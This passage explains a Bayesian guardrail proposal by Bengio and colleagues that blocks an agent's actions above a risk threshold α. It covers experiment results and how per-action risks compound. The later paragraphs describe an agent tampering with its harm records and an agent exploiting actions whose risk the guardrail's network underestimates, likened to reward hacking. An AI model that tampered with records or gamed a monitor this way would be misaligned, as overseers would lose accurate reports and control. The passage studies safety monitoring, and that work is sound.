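When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes with both less reward and more explosions. The experiment therefore shows the drawbacks of the guarantee more clearly than any practical advantage over averaging. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that caused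 an explosion half the time.

The limit on risk applies to each action separately, so small risks can still add up. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% risk, has a 93% chance of causing harm at least once.

Keeping several theories may also discourage an agent from tampering with the record of the harm it has done. One theory might predict when harm happens, and another when the system records it. The two make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so the evidence can't separate them, and with a small enough α the guardrail very probably keeps both. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt to tamper.

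Bengio and colleagues leave several problems open. They don't establish a limit on how many harmless actions the guardrail might block. Estimating the theories' probabilities and searching for the most cautious theory could also both take too much computation. A practical guardrail would probably use a neural network to make these estimates. The agent proposing the actions might then learn to find ones whose risk the network underestimates, just as language models find answers that reward models overrate.
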